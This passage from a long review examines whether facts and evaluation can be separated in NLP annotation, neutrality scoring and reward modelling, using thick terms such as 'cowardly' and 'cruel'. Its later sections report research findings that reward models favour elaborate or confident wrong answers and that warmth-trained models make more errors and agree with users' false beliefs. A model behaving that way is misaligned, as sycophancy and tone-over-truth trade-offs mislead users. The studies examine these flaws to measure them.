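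Neutrality scores can also confuse tone with content. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral report of a death from a harshly worded sentence about something harmless. A program judged by such a score could seem to improve an article by removing the bad news.

In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) scored facts and slant separately. A language model added a known slant to 60 news articles by inserting evaluative words, changing which people the sentences put first, or reordering the information. It had to leave six to ten listed facts per article intact. Three other models then tried to identify the slant and undo it. Their rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts but reversed only 4 to 7 per cent of the recorded changes. Even when the models correctly identified the type and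 direction of the slant, they reversed only about 7 per cent of the changes.

These results show that a rewrite can score well on facts while leaving most of the slant in place, but not that the facts and the evaluation were separable to begin with. The design depends on the assumption that an evaluative word can be inserted without changing any fact. Inserting "cowardly" to describe a minister's decision, for example, would leave every listed fact unchanged but add a claim about her motives that might be false.

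Milder words may not be enough to change how readers react, either. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model replace emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet, with more moderate synonyms. This had no effect on how trustworthy conservative readers found the headlines. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and trust rose. But reframing a headline is also more likely to change the conditions under which it is true.

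A better test of content would check whether each version of a sentence follows from the other. "He killed three policemen" follows from "He murdered three policemen", but not the reverse, so this test would detect a loss that BLEU misses. It would be much harder to apply to the sentence about the minister. Suppose a program replaces "Her retreat was cowardly" with "She withdrew because she was afraid of losing her seat." Kyle would say that the original doesn't follow from the new sentence, because the new one doesn't entail that anything was bad. Väyrynen could say that it does follow, if the new description captures what "cowardly" means. A person or model can't score the rewrite without taking a side in this dispute.

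### Is a classifier an outsider?

McDowell held that no outsider could learn a word like "cruel" without grasping its evaluative point. A classifier that correctly predicts, from descriptions of new acts, which ones people call cruel might seem to refute him, since nobody has given it a definition and it presumably has no stake in whether anyone is cruel.

But a classifier built from a language model isn't much of an outsider, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people condemn cruelty, excuse it and argue about whether something was cruel or only strict. McDowell's outsider may know which acts a community has called cruel, but he hasn't read its members' explanations of why they mind those acts.

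The experiments on attention heads suggest that models use this training. Liga and colleagues also tested their 14 models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from another research group, half of them acceptable and half not. A model typically had about a 0.9 chance of rating a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one. Removing the ten heads that serve every kind of evaluation reduced the difference between the two groups by 37 to 39 per cent, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent. This indicates that the models don't sort acts by neutral description alone, although the test did not involve the word "cruel".

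A critic of McDowell could reply that a language model only reproduces patterns and doesn't grasp the point of anything. If so, it applies the word correctly without grasping its point, which McDowell said could not happen. But it relies on people who do grasp it. A colour-blind shopper who had read thousands of reviews might predict quite well which tomatoes other people will call red. That would not show that anyone could have learned the word "red" if nobody had ever seen colours.

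For a fairer test, researchers would have to start with an untrained network and give it only neutral descriptions of acts, each with the community's verdict, "cruel" or "not cruel". Even if they removed every evaluative word from the descriptions, the remaining words might reveal the evaluation. When Webson and colleagues hid the party label from a simple one-layer probe, a four-layer probe could still recover it just as well as if they had hidden nothing.

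The network would also need a lot of information about the world. Judging whether it is cruel to refuse a child chocolate requires information about teeth, sweets and hurt feelings, and most text that provides it also shows how much these things matter to people. An inseparabilist might say we should expect this. A separabilist could answer that a shortage of neutral text is a practical problem and doesn't show that a neutral description of cruelty is impossible.

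If such a network classified even cases like the chocolate one correctly, that would support Hare's view that a neutral description can determine which acts are cruel.

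## Can annotators label facts and evaluation separately?

Training a network on neutral descriptions of cruel acts would require people who could write them and record the community's verdicts separately. In most annotation projects, people only sort whole sentences into evaluative and factual ones, and they find even this easier task difficult.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues tried this with TED talks. Twenty-four undergraduates practised Appraisal Theory for a semester and labelled 22 talks, with two students for each talk. They were to mark a sentence as non-evaluative only if it was "purely factual or neutral". For every other sentence, they chose one or more of three categories: Affect for feelings ("grateful"), Judgement for behaviour and character ("unfair"), and Appreciation for the quality of things ("boring"). A trained linguist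 then labelled 20 random sentences from each talk, 440 in all, and the researchers treated these labels as correct.

Because of the word "purely", a sentence that both reports a fact and evaluates something counts as evaluative, so "The minister's cowardly retreat killed the bill" would get the same label as "What a coward!"

### How much did they agree?

Two people who labelled sentences at random would still agree on some of them. Krippendorff's alpha, the main statistic in the TED study, corrects for this:

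α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the annotators disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share on which they would disagree if someone shuffled all their labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The table works through two invented cases of 100 sentences each.

| | Mixed text | Mostly evaluative text |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators choose "evaluative" | 45 | 68 |
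| Only the first does | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second does | 15 | 15 |
| Neither does | 25 | 2 |
| Actual disagreement, *D*ₒ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected disagreement, *D*ₑ | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Alpha | 0.38 | −0.06 |

In the mixed text, the two annotators produce 200 labels, of which 120 are "evaluative" and 80 are not. The chance that two labels drawn at random from these differ is 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199), or 0.48. The annotators agree on 70 sentences in both texts, but in the second text they would be expected to agree on about 72 by chance, so alpha is slightly negative.

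The students' average alpha for "evaluative" was 0.38, the same as for the mixed text. Agreement on the categories was lower, and lowest for Judgement, the category that covers "cowardly".

| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
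| Llama and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The language models Qwen, Llama and Mistral, working from written instructions, agreed with the linguist about the categories more than the students did. Imamovic and colleagues still consider both the human and the machine labels too unreliable for training classifiers.

The best model's main result, an F1 score of 0.77, sounds more encouraging. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of a model's "evaluative" labels that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of evaluative sentences it finds:

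F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

To get this result, the researchers trained Qwen on 60 per cent of the linguist's sentences and tested it on the rest. Qwen found 87 per cent of the evaluative sentences and classified roughly 70 per cent of all sentences correctly. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the test sentences were evaluative, so a program that called every sentence evaluative would have had an F1 of about 0.73, compared with Qwen's 0.77. Qwen's score was only for detecting evaluation, and when the researchers trained it to assign the three categories, its average F1 was 0.30.

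Before this training, all three models overused the Affect label. They correctly labelled at least 84 per cent of the sentences about feelings but at most 22 per cent of those that judged people. A model with this bias might well treat "cowardly" as a report of the minister's fear and miss the criticism.

### What the students confused

Some disagreements were about whether a sentence was evaluative. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as evaluative and another did not. The researchers agree with the first, because "badly" assesses the situation, and suggest that the second was tired or inattentive. But "badly lost" can also mean just "very lost", in which case the second student may have read the sentence correctly. Annotators also disagreed about "We have knowledge". The linguist and one of the students took it to imply that having knowledge is good, although it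 looks like a plain statement.

The students also disagreed about whose attitude was being expressed, or what it was about. A speaker mentioned people who "just didn't really like the music". One student chose Affect because disliking is a feeling, although the instructions covered only the speaker's own feelings. The other chose Judgement because the speaker seemed to be assessing those people. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Judgement, perhaps because "weird" often describes people, while the other chose Appreciation because the speaker was describing a period of time.

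Long sentences were another problem. One speaker said that biologists get "furious" with him because there is "absolutely" no evidence yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled only "furious" and the other only "absolutely", so they disagreed about the sentence without necessarily disagreeing about either word. Imamovic and colleagues recommend that annotators mark the exact words each label is based on, and that guidelines specify whether implied evaluations count.

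The low agreement doesn't show that facts and evaluation are inseparable. None of the annotators were native speakers of English, and the students had no chance to discuss their disagreements after labelling. One linguist set the correct answers, so a student could be marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation that the linguist didn't share.

### Earlier schemes

Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, labelled words instead of sentences. They argued that "the people opposed gun control" conveys nothing about the writer's opinion, while adding "selfish" before "people" can convey a stance on both gun control and people in the debate. They scored nouns and adjectives for social value, politeness, impact, factuality, sentiment and associated emotions. To save effort, they converted entries from existing dictionaries and obtained 7,578 words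 with labels for all six aspects.

Nine language researchers checked four of the aspects on 350 words. Their average agreement was 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. This is well above the TED students' agreement, but the researchers judged isolated words, so they didn't have to deal with long sentences or unclear targets. The dictionary-based labels matched the majority's choice 64 per cent of the time, and most mismatches were between a neutral label and a non-neutral one.

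The lexicon captures differences between near-synonyms, such as the positive social value of "persistent" and the negative social value of "relentless". Its "factuality" score measures whether a word stands for something tangible, not whether a statement is true, so "rocky" counts as factual and "tradition" does not. Someone who calls opponents of gun control "selfish" is claiming that they put themselves first, and none of the six aspects records that claim. The claim may be false, so inserting the word can affect whether a sentence is true as well as the writer's apparent attitude.

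In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) had at least three trained annotators label each of 16,123 Reddit comments for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Their coding guide uses the philosophers' distinction between thick and thin concepts, quoting Väyrynen, and adds a "thin morality" label for moral judgments that don't clearly involve any of the six concerns, such as "John is a good man." By majority vote, 2,414 comments received this label, more than received any one of the six.

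However, the guide uses "thick" to mean "related to one of the six concerns", which is not what philosophers mean. "Her retreat was cowardly" doesn't clearly involve any of the six, so an annotator could reasonably label it thin, although "cowardly" is a standard example of a thick term. Conversely, "I will never leave your side" counts as an expression of loyalty but contains no thick term. The guide also makes the labels mutually exclusive, so a comment that calls an act both cruel and wrong would receive only the label for care, and the verdict "wrong" would not be recorded.

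The effect in the second column of the worked table also appears in this corpus, where most kappa values were low, partly because moral comments were rare. Trager and colleagues therefore also calculated a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is, and this gave medium to high agreement. For two labels, it equals twice the share of agreement, minus one, which would be 0.40 in both columns of the table. But this version can be too generous, because annotators who never agree on which comments are about purity can still score well by agreeing that nearly all of them are not.

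Current work on news mostly keeps to the simpler task of labelling sentences as subjective or objective. Antici and colleagues had their annotators judge each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. They kept sentences that report emotions, because these are common in news and a corpus without them would be less useful in practice. The CheckThat! language technology competitions have set the same task in recent years. One entry, *HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), combined a language model with VAGO, a program that measures vagueness and subjectivity. The 2025 competition covered several languages, and *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) acknowledges that even human readers can't always tell whether a sentence is subjective. Better software can't remove that difficulty, because people supply the labels it has to match.

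### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

Annotators often disagree because nobody has told them whether to give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "descriptive" annotation, which surveys what annotators think, from "prescriptive" annotation, which has them apply one view set out in the guidelines. "Descriptive" here refers to the kind of annotation, not to the descriptive content of a word. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive annotation.

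The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

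Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between annotators, but a short definition did not. Annotators who had only the definition agreed as little as those giving their own opinions, which suggests that they were giving their own opinions too. The TED students' instructions were also short, so part of their disagreement may have the same cause.

High agreement shows only that people can apply a rule consistently. A rule that classified every post containing an exclamation mark as hateful would produce nearly perfect agreement. One advantage of written rules, according to Röttger and colleagues, is that outsiders can read the chosen view and object to it. They also point out that when annotators are applying a rule, a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the rule is inadequate. When annotators are giving opinions, a disagreement may also reflect a real difference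 in belief, and the labels alone don't show which of these caused it.

### Labels that are themselves thick

A guideline can't separate facts from evaluation very well if its own labels combine them. "Toxic", "harmful" and "qualified" each seem to both describe and evaluate. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a language model applies such words. It uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several reasonable interpretations and the model picks one, without the discussion that people might otherwise have had.

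"Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even a guideline that specifies emotional harm may leave unclear how upsetting a post has to be. When a manager asks a model which applicant is most qualified, "qualified" could mean productive, good at leading others or likely to work well in a team. The model's answer may rely on one of these meanings without any sign that others were possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this with what the philosopher Bell calls "descriptive masquerade", in which a thick concept is mistaken for a purely descriptive one. Bell's example is "obesity", which people often treat as a neutral medical term although it carries judgments about discipline and worth.

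When a model labels posts as toxic for a dataset, later researchers may treat the labels as facts, and classifiers trained on them will reproduce the model's interpretation. Human annotators can cause the same problem, especially if the published data contain only the majority's choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models make it worse because they are cheap, apply one tendency to a huge number of cases, and lack the appeal procedures of a court or medical body.

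One response is to replace the thick word with a technical definition. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses an attempt to do this with "intelligence", which the paper treats as thick because the word praises people and is also meant to describe their abilities. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists represent what the tests have in common with a statistical factor called *g*. Some researchers have proposed studying *g* instead of intelligence because its definition is purely mathematical.

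Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that this doesn't remove the values. *g* covers only performance across all mental tasks, so researchers must still decide how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, and people have long worried that *g* itself depends on which tests researchers include. Practical aims also influence these choices. The first IQ test, from 1905, was meant to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and psychologists often defend a test by showing that it predicts outcomes people consider important.

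A score can be purely factual even if people collect it because of something they value. Doctors measure blood pressure because they care about health, but a reading of 140 is still a fact. Similarly, a guideline could define a post as "toxic" if it contains a word from a certain list, and anyone could then check the label. Choosing the list would still be an evaluation, and people who saw the label without the guideline would still read "toxic" as a criticism. A neutral name, such as "contains a listed word", would avoid the second problem.

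### Two fields for the minister

Annotators could complete two fields for each sentence instead of choosing one label for the whole sentence. The first would list the claims that evidence could support or refute. The second would record any evaluation, along with its target (what it is about) and its holder (whose evaluation it is).

| Field | Entry for "The minister's cowardly retreat killed the bill" |
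|---|---|
| Checkable claims | The minister withdrew her support. The bill failed. It would have passed if she had held firm. She withdrew out of fear for herself. |
| Evaluation | Negative, conveyed by "cowardly". Target: the retreat. Holder: the writer. |

An annotator who regrets the bill's failure would not record that regret in the second field, because the writer hasn't evaluated the failure. For "The opposition leader called her retreat cowardly", the holder would be the opposition leader. The first field would contain the claim that he said this, which a transcript could confirm, but not the claim that she was afraid. With separate entries for target and holder, the students could also have recorded both the audience's dislike and any criticism of the audience in the TED sentence about the music.

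The hardest entry is "She withdrew out of fear for herself", which is meant to express the descriptive part of "cowardly". The four views of how evaluation relates to description predict different problems with it.

If "cowardly" works the way Frege thought "cur" does, nothing in the second field affects whether the sentence is true. The main danger is that annotators who admire the minister will mark accurate claims as false because they object to the wording. Researchers could check for this by showing other annotators a neutral version of the sentence and comparing the entries in the first field, which should match. But they would need a neutral counterpart for "cowardly", and "out of fear for herself" probably isn't one. Frege's notion of tone also includes hints that fit neither field, such as the contrast in "The minister is young but experienced". Annotators would have to leave such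 hints out or put them in the wrong field.

Separabilists have the most reason to like the scheme, but they disagree about how to use it. On Hare's view, a fact-checker who confirms every claim in the first field can call the sentence true, while on Kyle's view the retreat must also be bad in some way. Elstein and Hurka's analysis shows that the scheme lacks an entry for the judgment that the bill mattered more than the minister's seat. That judgment evaluates the bill rather than the retreat, and annotators are unlikely to record it unless the guidelines require it. Without it, nobody could see why two people who agree about the minister's fear disagree about whether the word applies.

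Inseparabilists expect the first field to fail on new cases. Researchers could test this by showing a second group only the completed fields and asking them to guess the writer's word. Someone who reads that a minister withdrew out of fear for herself, and that the writer disapproved, might guess "cowardly", "selfish" or "weak". If a separabilist like Hare is right, more detailed claims should gradually improve the guesses. If inseparabilists are right, each added claim will need exceptions, as the outsider's rules did in the case of the child and the chocolate. Even then, a modest improvement might be enough for a fact-checker, who needs to know which claims to look up, not exactly what "cowardly" means.

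On Väyrynen's pragmatic view, the condemnation comes from how people generally use "cowardly", so it can vary with the conversation. Annotators who see a single sentence, like those in the study of news articles, would have to fill in the second field from what speakers usually mean. If he is right, showing them the surrounding paragraph should change some of their answers about evaluation. Annotators would also have trouble naming the target of the evaluation. "The retreat was not cowardly" still suggests that cowardice is bad, but it doesn't criticise the retreat. Entering "the retreat" as the target of a negative evaluation would therefore be wrong, but leaving the field empty would lose the disapproval of cowardice. A guideline would need a separate option for evaluations of a general kind of conduct, whether it treats the evaluation as pragmatic or as a presupposition.

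### Telling disagreements apart

Two annotators who disagree about "cowardly" may be disagreeing about facts, the word's meaning or values. The disagreement is about facts if one thinks the minister was frightened and the other thinks she was following her party's orders. It is about meaning if they agree that she calmly calculated her chances of re-election, but only one of them thinks cowardice requires fear. It is about values if they agree that she was afraid and that a coward gives in to fear when something more important is at stake, but disagree about whether the bill was more important than her seat.

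A guideline could separate these cases with follow-up questions. Both annotators would first be given the same facts, such as "Assume that she was afraid of losing her seat." If their labels then match, they had disagreed about the facts. If not, each would explain their own label without using "cowardly" or a close synonym. If they accept each other's explanations and differ only about whether the word fits, they disagree about its meaning. If one still thinks the minister should have risked her seat and the other does not, they disagree about values.

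| Disagreement about | What would settle it | What the dataset should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A diary, a voting record or another source | One answer, with the evidence for it |
| Word meaning | A stipulated definition | One answer, with the definition |
| Values | Possibly nothing the guideline can provide | Each annotator's answer, with the reason |

This would combine the two approaches that Röttger and colleagues distinguish, because annotators would follow a rule about the word's meaning but give their own opinions about what matters. It would also make thick labels easier to interpret. People who disagree about whether a post is harmful might have different kinds of harm in mind, or might differ about how much harm they would accept to protect free speech. Careless mistakes would need a separate check, such as giving annotators the same sentence again a week later.

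Asking annotators to explain their labels takes time. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers rated the fairness of short texts, highlighted the words that influenced them, and explained how their own background had affected the rating. The workers thought more slowly and considered other people's points of view more often, and some changed their minds. But they took 32 minutes on average to reflect on their backgrounds and complete two rounds of labelling. A large project could ask for explanations only when annotators disagree, but it would then miss cases where they chose the same label for different reasons.

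The questions also assume that people can settle what a word means before they discuss values, which inseparabilists would deny for "cowardly". An annotator who thinks the minister was right to save her seat may say that cowards give in to fear "for no good reason". The annotator could be defining the word or defending the minister, and may not know which. Guidelines could include a version of the case in which the bill would have saved thousands of lives. If the annotator then calls the retreat cowardly, her definition probably hasn't changed, and her earlier answer depended on how little she valued the bill.

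## Do preference judgments reward truth or tone?

Annotators can explain their labels, but a preference pair usually records only which of two answers a judge chose.

If a reward model gives the answers scores of r(A) and r(B), the probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, and according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), it is the usual basis for reward models.

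*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers fit the scores. For each pair of answers, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the judge's choice. If the chosen answer leads by one point, its probability is 0.73 and the error is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the probability is 0.27 and the error is 1.31. The training program adjusts the model to make the average error as small as possible. If judges pick one answer over another 65 per cent of the time, the average error is smallest when that answer leads by about 0.6 points, because that lead gives it a probability of 65 per cent.

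### An invented example

A real reward model calculates its scores with a large neural network, so nobody can simply look up how much accuracy or tone contributed. To see how the two can trade off, suppose that the score were

r = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.8 × tone,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and tone runs from −1 (harsh) to 1 (kind). These weights are invented.

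Suppose a student asks a chatbot to check a proof that has an error in its third line. One answer points out the error and says she should have noticed it. The other calls the proof lovely. If accuracy earns 1.0 point, a kind tone adds 0.8 and a harsh tone subtracts 0.8, the accurate, harsh answer scores 0.2 and the inaccurate, kind one scores 0.8. Under a Bradley–Terry model, that 0.6-point gap means the accurate answer wins only about 35 per cent of the time.

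The judges in this example do care about accuracy. If both answers were equally kind, the accurate one would win 73 per cent of the time. It loses here because it is two points lower on tone, which lowers its score by 1.6 points relative to the other answer, and only one point higher on accuracy.

A developer who knew only the 35 per cent couldn't work out the weights, because judges with very different weights would produce the same figure. To tell them apart, she would need a matched pair: two answers with the same content but different tones. Both could point out the error in the third line, one kindly and one harshly. Because the answers are equally accurate, the result would depend only on the weight on tone.

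| Weights on accuracy and tone | Harsh truth beats kind falsehood | Kind truth beats harsh truth | Kind truth beats kind falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 35% | 83% | 73% |
| 2.0 and 1.3 | 35% | 93% | 88% |

The judges in the first row don't care about accuracy, while those in the last row care about it a great deal. You can tell them apart from the second or third column of results, but not from the first.

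### Words without a matched pair

If Frege was right about "cur", then "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" are a perfect matched pair because they differ only in tone. It is much harder to find a matched pair for "The guard's treatment of the prisoners was cruel." A developer might replace "cruel" with "harsh". Judges who prefer the new version may dislike the condemnation, or they may be choosing the answer they believe is true because they think the treatment was harsh but not cruel.

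If inseparabilists are right, no other wording keeps everything that "cruel" describes and drops the condemnation, so an experimenter can't vary one while holding the other fixed. The formula for r would have the same problem, because it gives accuracy and tone separate numbers. The developer could still measure how much judges prefer "harsh" to "cruel", but she couldn't call the result a preference about tone.

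Elstein and Hurka would also expect no such pair of sentences to be available, because they think the evaluation helps to determine which acts are cruel. But if, as Väyrynen argues, the condemnation is only a background implication, a sentence with the same truth conditions and no condemnation is possible, even if English has no convenient word for it.

### Confidence

Researchers have mostly studied features that are easier to vary than evaluative tone, such as confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers with five language models, using hidden instructions to make some answers authoritative and others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table excludes refusals.

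| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, while crowdworkers found the most in them. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors, but this doesn't explain why crowdworkers saw more. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, but a few mistaken checks would not easily explain why the crowdworkers' figures fall as the researchers' figures rise.

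In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality ratings with errors marked by a separate group of crowdworkers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive answers also received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but this could mean either that confidence made answers seem better or that good answers seemed more confident. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were about as good. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

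All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the experiment is about assertiveness rather than evaluation. These can vary independently. "The vote was certainly on Tuesday" is confident but neutral, and "That may have been a little cruel" is evaluative but hesitant. The researchers used a program that detects positive and negative sentiment as a rough measure of assertiveness, but harsh criticism can be as assertive as warm praise.

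### Length and formatting

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. They wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

The model with the best average scored the right answer higher in 89.0 per cent of comparisons when that answer had the more elaborate style, in 74.7 per cent when the styles matched, and in 46.6 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation and 4.47 to one made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66.

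Reward models have changed a good deal since 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but developers still use the difficult comparisons from RM-Bench to test their work, including *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models. Other recent work measures subtler features of style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. On average, this resemblance accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how they ranked answers, but in individual cases it accounted for 4 to 16 per cent.

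Bold type has no effect on whether a sentence is true, so it is clearly a matter of style. Length is harder to classify, because a detailed answer usually makes more claims than a summary, and a judge who prefers it may want the extra information. Neither feature has much to do with whether an answer praises or condemns anything.

### Warmth

The best-known evidence about tone and truth comes from training models to be warm, not from preference judgments. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported that such training caused more factual errors. They later published a revised version in *Nature* under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The figures below come from the revised version.

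In one study, researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained five language models on the warm answers and tested them on factual and medical questions. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user had expressed sadness. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the original models.

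Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers to test whether any retraining would have had this effect. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a different comparison was missing. They trained three smaller models on conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the share of correct answers on two of their tests, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

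| Model and test | Before training | After training on original answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original answers made all three models less accurate on both tests. Training on the warm rewrites instead gave lower accuracy than the originals in two of the six comparisons, higher accuracy in three and the same in one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to "distribution shift", meaning that training on long casual conversations prepares a model poorly for short factual questions.

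The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters on roughly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. The cold versions that mostly kept their accuracy were of larger models, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that their smallest model lost some general knowledge in training. Small models may therefore suffer from almost any retraining of this kind, while warmth does additional harm in some larger ones. Shi and colleagues also found an effect that distribution shift can't explain. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without retraining it, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. But similar instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent, so the effect of warmth evidently varies across models and tasks.

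Warmth is also compatible with disagreement. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, over several turns of conversation. Instructing models to hold their position under pressure and to be proportionately warm reduced sycophancy from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Instructions with similar rules but a neutral tone reduced it by another 5 to 18 points, depending on the model, but the models then failed much more often to acknowledge what users had told them about themselves. The comparison suggests that instructions can remove most of the sycophancy, though perhaps not all of it, while keeping the warmth.

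### Closer to evaluative wording

A warm answer can avoid evaluating anything, or it can condemn someone, as in "I'm so sorry, but what he did to you was cruel." Some recent research on reward models comes closer to studying evaluative wording. JudgeBiasBench, a test that *BiasReducer* uses, has separate categories for sentiment, assertiveness, sycophancy and length, so developers can at least avoid mistaking one for another. Sentiment still differs from evaluation because it also includes bad news.

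*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The difference must have come from the underlying language models, so even perfectly balanced judges might not produce a reward model that is neutral between evaluative words. However, the question asks for an opinion, so neither answer is more accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model would score "strict" above "cruel" when "cruel" was true.

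### Separate scores for separate qualities

Developers could ask for separate scores for accuracy and tone, then decide how much each should count. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a rubric, a list of qualities that are each scored, and fits a weight for each quality to preference judgments. The weights reveal some unwanted preferences. In one case, a Gemma model made the judgments using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Developers can change such a weight, and a larger penalty on sycophancy made the scores depend less on whether users said they liked the text under review.

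Separate scores help only if the people or models giving them can distinguish the qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an irrelevant answer, taken from a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it as less factual, even though its facts were unchanged and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a reward model that scored correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

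This remedy assumes that separabilists are right, and even they disagree about where "cowardly" should count. Suppose two judges agree that the minister was afraid, and both dislike a sentence that calls her retreat cowardly. One thinks her seat mattered more than the bill, so he scores the sentence low for accuracy. The other thinks the sentence is true but unkind, so he scores it low for tone. If the developer reduces the weight on tone, the second judge's objection counts for less, but the first judge's values still affect the accuracy score.

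### Matched pairs in practice

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) shows how useful matched pairs can be by comparing reward model scores for the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. The average difference would be zero if a model responded only to content, but it was nonzero for eight of the ten models. Each model scored different dialects higher on different topics, so the results don't fit a simple bias against one dialect.

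The method assumes that the two versions have the same truth conditions, which is plausible for a change of dialect. For evaluative words, this requires something like the identity thesis about slurs, that a loaded word and its neutral counterpart apply to exactly the same things. Suppose a developer treats "cruel" and "harsh" as a matched pair. If a judge prefers "harsh" because the guard was harsh but not cruel, the developer would wrongly count that preference as a bias towards gentle language.

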